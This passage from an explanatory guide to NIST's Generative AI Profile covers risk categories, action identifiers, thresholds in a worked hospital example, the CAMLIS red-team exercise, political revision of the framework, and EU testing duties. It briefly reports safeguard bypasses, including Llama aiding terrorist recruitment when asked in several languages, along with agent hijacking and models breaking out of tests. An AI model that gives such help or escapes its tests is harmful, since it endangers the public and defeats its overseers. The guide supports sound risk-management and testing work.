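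The profile also needs to name who can make decisions. CSET separates the authority to sign off a task from the authority to accept a risk. An IT manager might confirm that the hospital has completed the test, but only the medical director can decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable.

### The 12 risks

NIST limited its list to risks that generative AI creates or worsens and for which there was already evidence in 2024. It left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The last column of the table shows one possible grouping, which NIST offers in a footnote.

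| Risk | What it means | NIST's group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | The model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | It states false things confidently | Model failure |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | It produces threats, hate speech, or advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Model failure |
| Data Privacy | It leaks personal information or works it out from other data | All three groups |
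| Environmental Impacts | Training and running it use a lot of energy and other resources | Effects on society |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | It treats some groups worse than others, or makes everything it writes too alike | Model failure |
| Human-AI Configuration | People trust it too much, distrust it without reason or become attached to it | Misuse |
| Information Integrity | It makes false or misleading material easier to produce and spread | Misuse |
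| Information Security | It helps people hack other systems, and attackers can target the model itself | Misuse |
| Intellectual Property | It copies protected work or reveals trade secrets | Effects on society |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | It makes sexual images of children, or of adults who haven't consented | Misuse |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | It contains data or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked | Model failure |

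The grouping is useful because each group calls for different work. The hospital can find many model failures by testing ordinary use, but for misuse it needs a threat model and probably a red team. One hospital can do little about most effects on society except choose its supplier carefully.

Some of the placements are odd, though. Human-AI Configuration is under misuse, although a tired doctor who trusts a false summary isn't misusing anything. This may be because NIST's April 2024 draft included abuse and misuse by people in its definition of the risk. The final definition dropped those words.

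Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, suggested grouping the risks by who contributes to the harm, among other options. That scheme would place Human-AI Configuration with users who mean no harm, which suits the hospital much better. They also pointed out that some entries contribute to other risks rather than being separate ones. Badly checked data from a supplier harms patients indirectly, by making false or biased summaries more likely. They wanted NIST to add six risks, including job losses from automation and people losing control of AI systems, but none became a separate entry.

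Murray and colleagues' most practical advice was to limit the overlap between risks so that one person can be responsible for each. The hospital could keep NIST's names, which its suppliers will recognise, but split a risk in two if different people would handle each part. Data Privacy might be split into leaks through the tool, handled by the hospital's security lead, and the supplier's use of patient notes in training, handled by the hospital's lawyer.

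Not all 12 risks need the same attention. Abusive images are hardly a concern with a text tool that only doctors can use, so the hospital needs only one sentence to explain why it has set that risk aside.

### Attaching actions to the AI RMF

Every suggested action has an identifier. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on deciding how much risk management a system needs. The prefixes MP, MS and MG stand for Map, Measure and Manage. The table lists five of the actions in shortened form.

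| Identifier | Suggested action | Risks that NIST attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and review them when deciding whether to deploy | CBRN Information or Capabilities; Confabulation; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| GV-1.3-007 | Prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system whose risk is unacceptable | CBRN Information or Capabilities; Information Security; Information Integrity |
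| MP-2.3-001 | Check output against known facts, using several methods of evaluation | Information Integrity |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system's resistance to prompt injection, data poisoning, use in attacks on other systems, and similar threats | Information Security; Harmful Bias and Homogenization; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for switching the system off, and review them regularly | Information Security |

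Below the actions for each subcategory, NIST lists the kinds of work involved, such as "Governance and Oversight" for Govern 1.3. The list applies to the whole subcategory, so it doesn't specify who should carry out a particular action.

The risk labels are a convenient way to search the profile, but they are incomplete. Eighteen actions carry the Confabulation label, and none of them is under Map. A hospital that searched only for that label would miss MP-2.3-001, which may be the most useful action for catching false statements. It would also miss the plan to halt the system and the criteria for switching it off.

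The numbering of actions changed between the draft and the final version of July 2024, so citations should use the final identifiers. Murray and colleagues, commenting on the draft, cited the action on minimum thresholds as GV-4.3-003, which in the final version refers to an action on sharing information about harm.

The final profile has 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The draft had more than 400, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. The 212 actions cover 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system's behaviour in use, has no actions, although CSET rates it as a high priority for a system operator in its example. Actions under Manage 4.1 partly cover this monitoring, but the hospital shouldn't assume that a subcategory is unimportant just because NIST suggested no actions for it.

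The gaps come from the way NIST wrote the profile. It relied on a public working group that concentrated on four themes, and NIST drew most of the actions from them:

- **Governance:** the organisation decides who oversees generative AI, what staff may use it for and how it will vet suppliers. It can often extend rules that it already has for other technology.
- **Content provenance:** people can trace where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or changed it. Methods include watermarks and metadata, which is information stored with a file about its origin.
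- **Testing before release:** the organisation measures what the system can do and how it fails before people depend on it.
- **Incident disclosure:** the organisation records failures and tells those who need to know. GV-4.3-002 suggests a minimum record with the date, a description, the impact and the people affected, among other details.

The choice of themes affected how many actions each risk received. About a third of the 212 actions are labeled Information Integrity, many of them because they deal with provenance, while only four are labeled with the environmental risk. These counts don't measure how serious the risks are. For the hospital, provenance might mean little more than marking each summary as an AI draft and linking every statement to the note it came from.

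An established security programme may already cover part of the list. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) maps NIST's actions to a catalogue of common security and compliance controls. GV-3.2-005, on threat modelling, overlaps with an existing control, but GV-1.7-002, on what to consider when retiring a generative AI system, has no match. The hospital would have to write that part from scratch, including what happens to the patient data the tool has stored.

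### Red-teaming and the limits of tests

Eleven of the 212 actions mention red-teaming or red-teamers, and seven of those are under Measure. Three set a fairly specific target for red-teaming: resistance to attack (MS-2.7-007), leaks of training data or confidential information (MS-2.10-001), and bias (MS-2.11-002). In several others, red-teaming is only one option. MP-5.1-005, for example, lists role-playing, red-teaming and "chaos testing" (disrupting a system on purpose) as ways to find unforeseen failures. Two more actions call for regular "adversarial testing" without mentioning red-teaming.

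In an appendix, NIST classes red-teaming as "structured public feedback", along with field tests and methods such as focus groups and surveys. This classification fits NIST's interest in who takes part. NIST links the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise, and recommends people who know the setting in which the system will be used. For the hospital, that means at least one doctor who writes discharge summaries. NIST also describes the four types of team covered earlier, and advises organisations to analyse a red team's results further before changing any policy.

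Two of the actions would improve almost any exercise. MS-1.3-003 keeps people who helped develop a model from running the feedback exercises on it. MS-2.8-002 calls for a record of the instructions given to red-teamers, which is useful because changing only the wording can change how many attacks succeed. But the profile doesn't specify how long an exercise should last, how many people it needs or what counts as a successful attack.

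NIST warns that current methods for testing generative AI before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use. Its examples include professional licensing exams and jailbreak tests.

The hospital should therefore choose measurements that closely reflect how it uses the tool. The table lists a suggested measurement for each of six risks.

| Risk | What the hospital could measure | How |
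|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Share of summaries with a false statement that could change treatment | Doctors compare summaries with the full notes |
| Data Privacy | Whether an attacker can get another patient's details into a summary | Red-teaming on invented patients |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Difference in error rates between patients who needed an interpreter and those who didn't | The same comparison, split by group, with enough patients in each |
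| Human-AI Configuration | Share of planted errors that doctors catch before signing | An experiment on invented patients |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Number of model changes that the supplier failed to announce | Version records |
| Environmental Impacts | Energy used per summary | The supplier's estimate, if it has one |

The last of these may not be possible. NIST noted in 2024 that there was no agreed way to estimate the environmental impact of generative AI. MS-1.1-009 suggests recording risks that can't be quantified and explaining why they can't. Leaving the entry blank would be worse, because a reader might assume the risk was small.

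### No numbers, no required method, no order of priority

GV-1.3-002 suggests minimum thresholds, but NIST doesn't give a figure for any of them. It also doesn't require a particular test for any risk or rank the 212 actions. The figures are missing because the AI RMF leaves risk tolerance to its users. NIST explains that the acceptable level of risk depends on the use, the law and the organisation. The framework does advise organisations to deal with their highest risks first, and to stop development and deployment safely when a risk is unacceptable.

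The draft marked some subcategories as "foundational" and treated their actions as the minimum an organisation should carry out. SIIA counted more than 315 actions in that minimum. It argued that this was too many for small and medium-sized companies, and that not every system or organisation needed all of them. Murray and colleagues also thought the label covered too much, but they wanted NIST to label individual actions, rather than whole subcategories, as core or non-core. NIST cut the list of actions roughly in half and dropped the "foundational" label, so the final version sets no minimum.

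There are good reasons to leave the details to the user. One false statement in every hundred summaries might be tolerable in a tool that writes up staff meetings but would be alarming in one that lists patients' medicines. A fixed limit would also become outdated as models improve, and suppliers might stop reducing errors once they met it. Requiring a particular method could be even worse if it turned out to be a poor one. SIIA made this point about outside audits of generative AI, which had no standard procedure in 2024.

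However, a hospital that has to choose its own threshold can choose one that the product already meets. If two hospitals define an error differently, they can't compare their results, and a supplier can quote the more favourable result. Murray and colleagues wanted the profile to give more prominence to the levels of risk and capability at which a developer should stop. Flexibility doesn't always help small organisations either. A clinic with three doctors would struggle with 315 actions, but it might also struggle to choose a sample size, and with a sensible default it wouldn't have to hire a statistician.

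No single error rate could suit both meeting notes and medicine lists, so NIST was probably right not to set one. It could still have asked every user to choose and record a threshold, a sample size and an owner before the test. That would stop organisations from quietly changing the threshold to fit the result. A short list of actions to start with would also help, and GV-1.3-002 and GV-1.3-007 are obvious candidates. In the meantime, organisations can set priorities themselves, as CSET's template does by rating each subcategory low, medium or high for a particular user and stage of the system's life.

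### A complete entry for the discharge tool

NIST gives the example of a false summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The entry below shows how the hospital might deal with that risk. The identifiers are real, but the hospital and its numbers are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Confabulation. The draft summary states something that the patient's notes contradict or don't support, and the error could change treatment. |
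| Scope | Adult discharge summaries in English, from release 2.3 of the tool. A doctor checks and signs every summary. Facts that the tool leaves out have a separate entry. |
| Actions | Before launch: GV-1.3-002 (thresholds), MP-2.3-001 (comparison with known facts), MS-2.5-003 (checking sources and citations), MS-4.2-002 (testing in real conditions). After launch: MG-4.1-002 (monitoring), MG-4.3-002 (recording errors and near-misses), MG-2.4-004 (criteria for switching off), MG-3.2-009 (retraining or retiring a model outside its limits). |
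| Test | The tool drafts summaries for past patients. Two doctors independently compare each draft with the full notes and follow every link to a source. A third settles disagreements. If the tool passes, two wards try it for four weeks. |
| Sample size | 1,000 adult patients, chosen at random from last year's discharges, with one summary each |
| Threshold | The trial on the wards can start only if at most 4 of the 1,000 drafts contain a serious false statement. The hospital set this limit before it saw any results. |
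| Owner | The medical director, who can refuse the launch or switch the tool off without asking anyone |
| Response to a failed test | The tool goes back to the supplier. The hospital tests a corrected version on 1,000 new patients. |
| Response after launch | Two doctors check 100 random drafts a week. Two serious false statements in a week start an investigation, and three switch the tool off. Doctors then write summaries by hand, as they did before. |
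| Next review | After any change to the model, instructions or record system, after any harm to a patient, and otherwise after 12 months |

The hospital bases its threshold on the error rate patients already face. NIST notes that a system meant to assist or replace people needs a human baseline for comparison. Suppose an earlier audit found serious errors in about 1% of the summaries doctors wrote themselves. The hospital wants good evidence that the tool does better, with serious errors in fewer than 1% of its drafts.

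Three hundred summaries without a serious error would provide that evidence, by the calculation in the section on choosing a test. But a tool with a true serious-error rate of 0.3%, which the hospital would be happy to use, has only a 41% chance of passing that test, so the hospital would reject such a tool more often than not.

A larger sample lets the hospital tolerate a few errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing the test in the table is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of

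C(1000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k summaries out of 1,000. A tool with a true rate of 1% would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.3% would pass about 82% of the time. The hospital could improve the second figure with a still larger sample, but checking already takes a lot of work. At ten minutes per summary, two doctors reading 1,000 summaries each would spend about 333 hours on them.

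The second doctor is worth the expense. If one doctor notices 80% of the serious false statements, a tool with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 0.8%, and its chance of passing would rise from 3% to about 10%. Two doctors who each independently notice 80% would together miss only 4% of the errors, and the tool's chance of passing would fall back to about 4%. In practice, both doctors may miss the same subtle errors, so the chance is probably between 4% and 10%.

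If the tool's rate stayed at 0.3%, the weekly limits would trigger about two investigations a year by chance alone and switch the tool off about once every five years.

Even a tool that passes will make mistakes. If the hospital discharges 100 adults a day, a rate of 0.3% means about 110 drafts a year with a serious false statement. If the doctors who sign them catch 80%, about 22 reach patients. If the doctors come to trust the tool and catch only half, about 55 do, although the tool hasn't changed. The entry for Human-AI Configuration therefore needs its own test and threshold, and the medical director should look at both entries before approving the launch.

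### Planning for revision

The hospital should decide in advance when it will revisit the profile. CSET recommends trying a profile out with its users, then updating it either on a schedule or after particular test results. A new use should also prompt a review. If surgeons want the tool to summarise operations, MP-4.1-008 suggests assessing the risks again, since 1,000 good discharge summaries are weak evidence that the tool will summarise operations well.

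Each entry should also record which edition of NIST's text it relies on. NIST has promised that future versions of the Generative AI Profile will add subcategories, risks and actions, and it is already revising the AI RMF. An identifier's meaning may change again, as it did for GV-4.3-003, so the hospital should add a short description beside each one.

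## Testing the profile in use and revising it

The hospital can check its draft profile by giving the risk list to people attacking a real system and asking whether the list helps them. NIST's Generative AI Profile had a similar trial in October 2024, three months after its release, at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia.

### Two days at CAMLIS

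Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public evaluations of AI, organised the exercise with a US government partner. According to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the exercise was meant both to find each system's weaknesses and judge its maker's approach to security, and to find out how useful the profile was as a framework for evaluating generative AI. They don't name the partner, but The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

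The red-teamers had to qualify through an online contest linked to the ARIA pilot and open to any adult living in the United States. In September and October, 457 people enrolled, and the organisers drew the CAMLIS teams from the 30 highest scorers, roughly the top 7%. Not all of them were engineers, and in the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a participant with a humanities PhD recalls that plain language was often enough to get past the safeguards.

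Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Companies that volunteer may be more confident in their products than most, so the four aren't a representative sample.

The red-teamers worked in two teams and tried to make each system produce forbidden output in six of the profile's risk categories. They then judged how well each category had served as a guide. The Decoder reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when the testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks.

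The figure of 139 includes only successes, so it does not measure the attack success rate or severity. It does show that a few dozen skilled people can find many flaws in a weekend's work.

### Which risk categories worked

The risk list itself did less well, with some categories reportedly too vague to be useful in practice. Neither The Decoder nor Kennedy and colleagues identify them, so the last column below is an inference from the tasks about where testers may have had trouble.

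| Risk in the profile | What the testers looked for | Where two testers might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy | The system reveals personal data | Rarely, since they can check whether a private record appeared |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Llama helps someone join a terrorist group | Whether general information counts as help |
| Information Security | The system gives guidance for a cyberattack | Whether the same guidance would be normal advice for a defender |
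| Information Integrity | The system spreads disinformation | Whether a claim is false, and whether anyone meant to deceive |
| Human-AI Configuration | The system fosters an unhealthy emotional bond | Almost everything, because a bond takes weeks to form and the test lasted two days |

If this is right, Data Privacy probably worked best and Human-AI Configuration worst. Some of the profile's other risks, such as Environmental Impacts, can't sensibly be red-teamed.

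Kennedy and colleagues think popular risk lists are too general for most exercises, because norms and ways of speaking differ from place to place. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on a challenge about bias across nine countries and languages. The partners developed a method for finding harms specific to each culture, and the results supplied data for new benchmarks. The organisers' favourable view of public red-teaming should be discounted somewhat because they are describing their own events, but the failures in Marathi and Telugu support their point about language.

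The hospital can measure vagueness before it relies on a list. Suppose it writes 100 short descriptions of failures and asks two people to sort them into the 12 risks independently. They agree on 70, and would have agreed on 25 by chance. A common agreement score, Cohen's kappa, is then

(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60,

which is well above chance but far from perfect. The hospital should also look at each risk separately. If at least one person put 12 of the failures under Human-AI Configuration but both did so for only three, the definition needs work. This would take two people perhaps a day, and NIST could do the same with the 139 failures from CAMLIS.

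### The unpublished report

The participants' findings went into a report that NIST never released. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same blogger notes that this was in January 2025, the month a new president took office, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the government had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected the reason was resistance to diversity, equity and inclusion topics. Another theory is that officials had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

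A former NIST employee told WIRED that such work was already very difficult to publish under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If that is right, the change of president can't be the whole explanation. All of this rests on anonymous accounts, so the motive remains unproven. Whatever the motive, organisations have kept using the risk list for two years without learning which parts of it confused the people who tried it out.

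### What has dated since July 2024

NIST hasn't changed the profile's text since its release, though AI systems have changed a great deal. The profile leaves out "speculative" risks from more advanced systems, which was reasonable because a hospital can't plan for every risk somebody might imagine. But it has no entry for people losing control of AI systems. Since 2024, models under test have broken into the real systems of several organisations, and NIST, the NSA and CISA have issued practices for such incidents, so this risk is no longer speculative. NIST can still list only risks with some evidence behind them, but it has to consider the evidence available in 2026.

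The profile also contains little about agents. Most of its 12 risks concern things a model might write, draw or reveal. The pharmacy chain's agent can pay out refunds, and a hijacked agent can do whatever its logins permit. CyberScoop reports that researchers combined several vulnerabilities with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent with a 50% success rate. The profile's Information Security risk covers the attack, but a company that followed the profile might never ask why the agent had so much access.

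NIST is filling this gap in documents other than the Generative AI Profile. By March 2026, it had received about 400 responses to a request for information on securing agents and had listed agent security guidelines as forthcoming, according to a NIST presentation (2026). Its November draft on attacks against AI focuses on agents and gives them their own index. NIST (2026) announced that comments on the draft close on 18 December.

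The third dated passage concerns biological weapons. In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Later evidence is mixed. A laboratory trial of novices detected no clear effect, but a computer-based trial found a large one. Developers and governments act as if the help could be more than minimal. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI supplied prototype safeguards, models without guardrails and its internal policy guidance, CyberScoop reports. A hospital that relied on the 2024 passage would probably give this risk too little attention when choosing a model for its research laboratory.

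### The revision of the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI RMF. The instruction doesn't mention the Generative AI Profile, but the profile's actions are organized under the framework's subcategories, and NIST would find it awkward to delete a subject from one document and keep it in the other.

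Three of the 12 risks are directly exposed. How much they would lose depends on whether NIST removes words or whole subjects.

| Term to remove | Risk in the profile | If NIST removes only the wording | If NIST removes the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information Integrity | Actions on tracing where content came from could stay almost unchanged | About a third of the 212 actions carry this label and would need review |
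| DEI | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | The framework would stop asking for diversity and equity in the workforce | Nothing would prompt the hospital to compare error rates between groups of patients |
| Climate change | Environmental Impacts | The hospital could still record the energy used per summary | The four environmental actions would go |

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* can be read either way. It warns that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes, and it lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm. One of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI is being fair, with harmful bias managed. It isn't obvious whether that counts as a reference to DEI.

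The Action Plan groups this instruction with measures to protect free speech and keep AI systems objective. Its supporters have a serious argument about misinformation. People disagree about what is false in politics, and when a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk, a cautious company may suppress lawful opinions. This pressure can exist even though the AI RMF is voluntary. Vice President JD Vance raised a broader objection at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he warned against "hand-wringing about safety" and said that excessive regulation could kill the industry, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That is a weaker reason to edit the AI RMF because the framework does not regulate anyone.

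Critics can reply that deleting the words won't stop the failures. If the discharge tool makes twice as many serious errors for patients who needed an interpreter, those patients are in more danger whatever anyone calls the difference. The civil rights groups that commented on AI 800-2 wanted NIST to do more testing of this kind. A framework is also harder to build on if its list of risks changes with politics. In a keynote on NIST's AI work, Schlenoff quotes IBM's advice that American diplomacy should keep using the AI RMF to align allies' policies. IBM wasn't discussing the deletions, but allies that still care about bias and energy use may find a framework that covers less to be less attractive.

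The supporters' case is strongest for misinformation and much weaker for the other two, because comparing error rates between patients or recording a data centre's electricity use requires no political opinion. Even for misinformation, NIST could meet the objection by naming specific acts that a tester can check, such as inventing a quotation from a real person or forging a hospital notice. That would also help with the vagueness that testers complained about at CAMLIS.

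In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework under future work. It says on its framework page that a revision is under way but provides no draft or date. Version 1.0, from January 2023, remains the current edition until NIST publishes the revision. The administration's priorities may also shift before then. Platformer reported in 2026 that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider their dismissal of AI safety.

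### Other ways to extend a framework

NIST could update the Generative AI Profile by adding more risks and actions to the same layout. Other profiles show some alternatives.

The University of California, Berkeley publishes an *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models* (version 1.1, 2025), which also builds on the AI RMF. It is mainly for the companies that develop large models, so it can be more specific about who does what. Its short list of high-priority steps includes setting limits on unacceptable risk, red-teaming for dangerous capabilities and making an explicit decision on whether to go ahead. Under the profile, developers should consider catastrophic harm and keep track of serious risks even if nobody can measure them yet, whereas NIST decided to leave speculative risks out. A hospital can't carry out most of the steps, but it could use them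 as a list of questions for its supplier.

**The Cyber AI Profile.** This NIST document extends a different framework, the agency's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three focus areas:

- **Secure:** protecting AI systems. The hospital would have to stop someone from planting instructions in the notes that its discharge tool reads.
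- **Defend:** using AI for security. The hospital might use a model to spot a login that opens an unusual number of patient records.
- **Thwart:** resisting attacks that use AI, such as a convincing fake email from the medical director.

The draft Cyber AI Profile proposes a priority level from 1 to 3 for each subcategory (Farmer, 2026, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). The Generative AI Profile has no such ranking. If the hospital's manager spent 15 minutes on each of that profile's 212 actions, deciding which ones mattered would take 53 hours. Priority levels would let the manager begin with the urgent ones, but they can be wrong for a particular organisation, and a level set in 2025 may not suit the attacks of 2027.

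NIST released the Cyber AI Profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The next stage is an initial public draft. Participants at a January workshop discussed whether the profile would stay stable, according to NIST's summary. A hospital that has spent months matching its controls to a profile won't want to start again every year. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the document as a benchmark for diligence, which would make sudden changes even more burdensome.

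NIST has published only a two-page concept note for its critical-infrastructure profile, dated 7 April 2026, and is recruiting a community of interest to comment on the work. The profile will be for organisations that run services such as power, water and health care. NIST wants it to help them choose risk practices and then give their suppliers requirements that the suppliers can act on. The note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, plant monitoring systems, and robots with backup safety controls.

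The note puts unusual emphasis on what happens when AI fails. It calls for predictable behaviour, "graceful degradation" (losing performance gradually instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation. For example, a waterworks might use AI to set its chlorine dose after engineers have tested the system with river water between 2°C and 24°C. If the river reached 27°C, a fail-safe system would detect that the temperature was outside the tested range, return to a fixed formula and alert an operator. Without that safeguard, the AI would keep setting doses at a temperature where a low average error rate in testing might not hold.

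Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If they are right, a profile that is still a concept note eight months after its announcement will come too late for many of the systems it is meant to cover. Operators can already use the note's best idea by writing a fallback into each contract.

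| Profile | Main users | How it sets priorities | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | Any organisation that builds or uses generative AI | It doesn't | Final, July 2024 |
| Berkeley profile | Developers of general-purpose models | A short set of high-priority steps | Published, version 1.1; voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity and AI staff | A level from 1 to 3 for each subcategory | Preliminary draft |
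| Critical-infrastructure profile | Operators of essential services | Not yet decided | Concept note |

### What a revised Generative AI Profile would need

NIST should first fix the risk definitions that confused testers at CAMLIS. Each risk should come with one example that counts, one that doesn't, and a short explanation. For Human-AI Configuration, a patient who cancels an appointment because a chatbot told her she didn't need a doctor might count, while a patient who thanks the chatbot wouldn't. NIST should then have people who didn't write the definitions use them to sort real failures, and publish the agreement score for each risk.

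The profile should also ask for tests in every language that a system's users speak. Llama's failures in four languages show why. Suppose 90% of the pharmacy chain's customers write in English and get unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, while the other 10% get them 5% of the time. The true rate over all customers is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%,

more than three times what an English-only test would find. Testing 20 languages thoroughly would be expensive, but the chain can start with the two or three that most of its other customers use.

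Agents need a separate entry because some have been hijacked and some models have broken out of their tests. The entry should begin by listing what the agent can do, including which records it can read, how much money it can move and whom it can contact. For each, the organisation would record a limit that software outside the model enforces. The pharmacy's agent can refund up to $40, so the payment system should reject a refund of $41 even if the model has high confidence that the customer deserves it. Like a red-team plan, the entry should cover actions that an attacker directs and actions that nobody instructed.

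A success rate alone would be a poor measure for this entry, because it depends heavily on the attacker's effort. NIST says its testing centre has built an automated red-teaming system that measures how much effort an attacker needs to exploit a model. An organisation could likewise report that attackers needed 30 attempts to get an undue refund before a repair and 3,000 after it. That number still depends on the attacker's skill, but it gives the board a better idea of how much the repair helped.

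Participants at NIST's incident workshop in May 2026 warned that automated attacks and failing agents may act faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reports. The Generative AI Profile already suggests criteria for switching a system off. A revised version could also recommend an automatic cut-off and the fallback described in the critical-infrastructure note. At the pharmacy, for example, five refunds in a minute could suspend the agent's access to payments and send customers to a human. A threshold set too low would leave honest customers waiting whenever the shop was busy, so the chain would have to test it on past orders first.

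The outdated sentence on biological threats needs a different fix. Any statement about what models can or can't do should include the date of the evidence, the models involved, and an event that triggers a review, such as a new uplift study. NIST could keep these statements in an annex that it updates every six months, and keep the risk names and action numbers unchanged for several years. This would address most of the worry about stability, because the hospital would reread a few pages twice a year instead of rebuilding its own profile.

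Priority levels for each kind of organisation would also be useful. A developer could start with red-teaming for dangerous capabilities, as the Berkeley profile recommends, and a hospital could start with the threshold and the plan to halt a system. NIST may be wary of this after the complaints about its "foundational" label, but ten starting actions for each kind of organisation would impose much less, and anyone with a good reason could ignore them.

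Finally, before the next trial of the profile, NIST and the organisers should agree in writing on a publication date, what they will withhold for security, and the organisers' right to publish if NIST doesn't. The companies whose products are tested would want time to fix any flaws before publication, and 90 days would usually be enough. Some companies might decline to volunteer on those terms. NIST would then have fewer systems to test, but the people who use its risk list would find out what was wrong with the list.

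## Showing regulators and customers that the testing was done

Even a much better Generative AI Profile would be voluntary, but a voluntary document can gain force in four ways:

- **A law refers to it.** Texas, for example, names the Generative AI Profile in its AI statute.
- **A contract requires it.** If the pharmacy chain's supplier promises to follow NIST's draft AI 800-2 and doesn't, the supplier is in breach of contract.
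- **A supervisor asks about it.** American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that it was in fact a rule, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.
- **A court uses it to judge reasonable care.** In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No law required radios, and most tug owners didn't supply them.

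By the logic of the tug case, the hospital couldn't defend itself just by showing that other hospitals also skipped testing. Its position would be worse if a well-known guideline had recommended the test. It's hard to predict how a court would apply this reasoning to a discharge tool.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its main testing duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Neither the pharmacy chain nor the hospital develops such a model, but the companies behind their tools may well.

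Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article doesn't name a protocol, and the international red-teaming document, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is unfinished. A developer therefore has to justify its own choice of method.

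The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives much more detail. A developer that signs it accepts these commitments, among others:

- **Rigour:** evaluations should be valid and reproducible, with enough elicitation to match what realistic attackers could get from the model.
- **Resources:** evaluators need suitable access, information, computing and time. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.
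- **Outside evaluators:** independent experts test the model as well as the developer's own staff. The developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.
- **Evidence:** the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of input and output from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

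The random samples are particularly useful because they let a regulator see ordinary results as well as those a developer would choose to show. The exceptions for outside evaluators are weaker. A developer that doesn't want outsiders has little reason to search hard for them, and what counts as "qualified" is still open to argument. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also sought expert advice on "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

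A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so by other means.

### What the EU can enforce now

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

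The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can't do this often, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. For most models, the office will have to rely on documents that the developer wrote.

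If the chain serves customers in the EU, its chatbot must identify itself as an automated system. The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include testing, don't apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### California, New York and Texas

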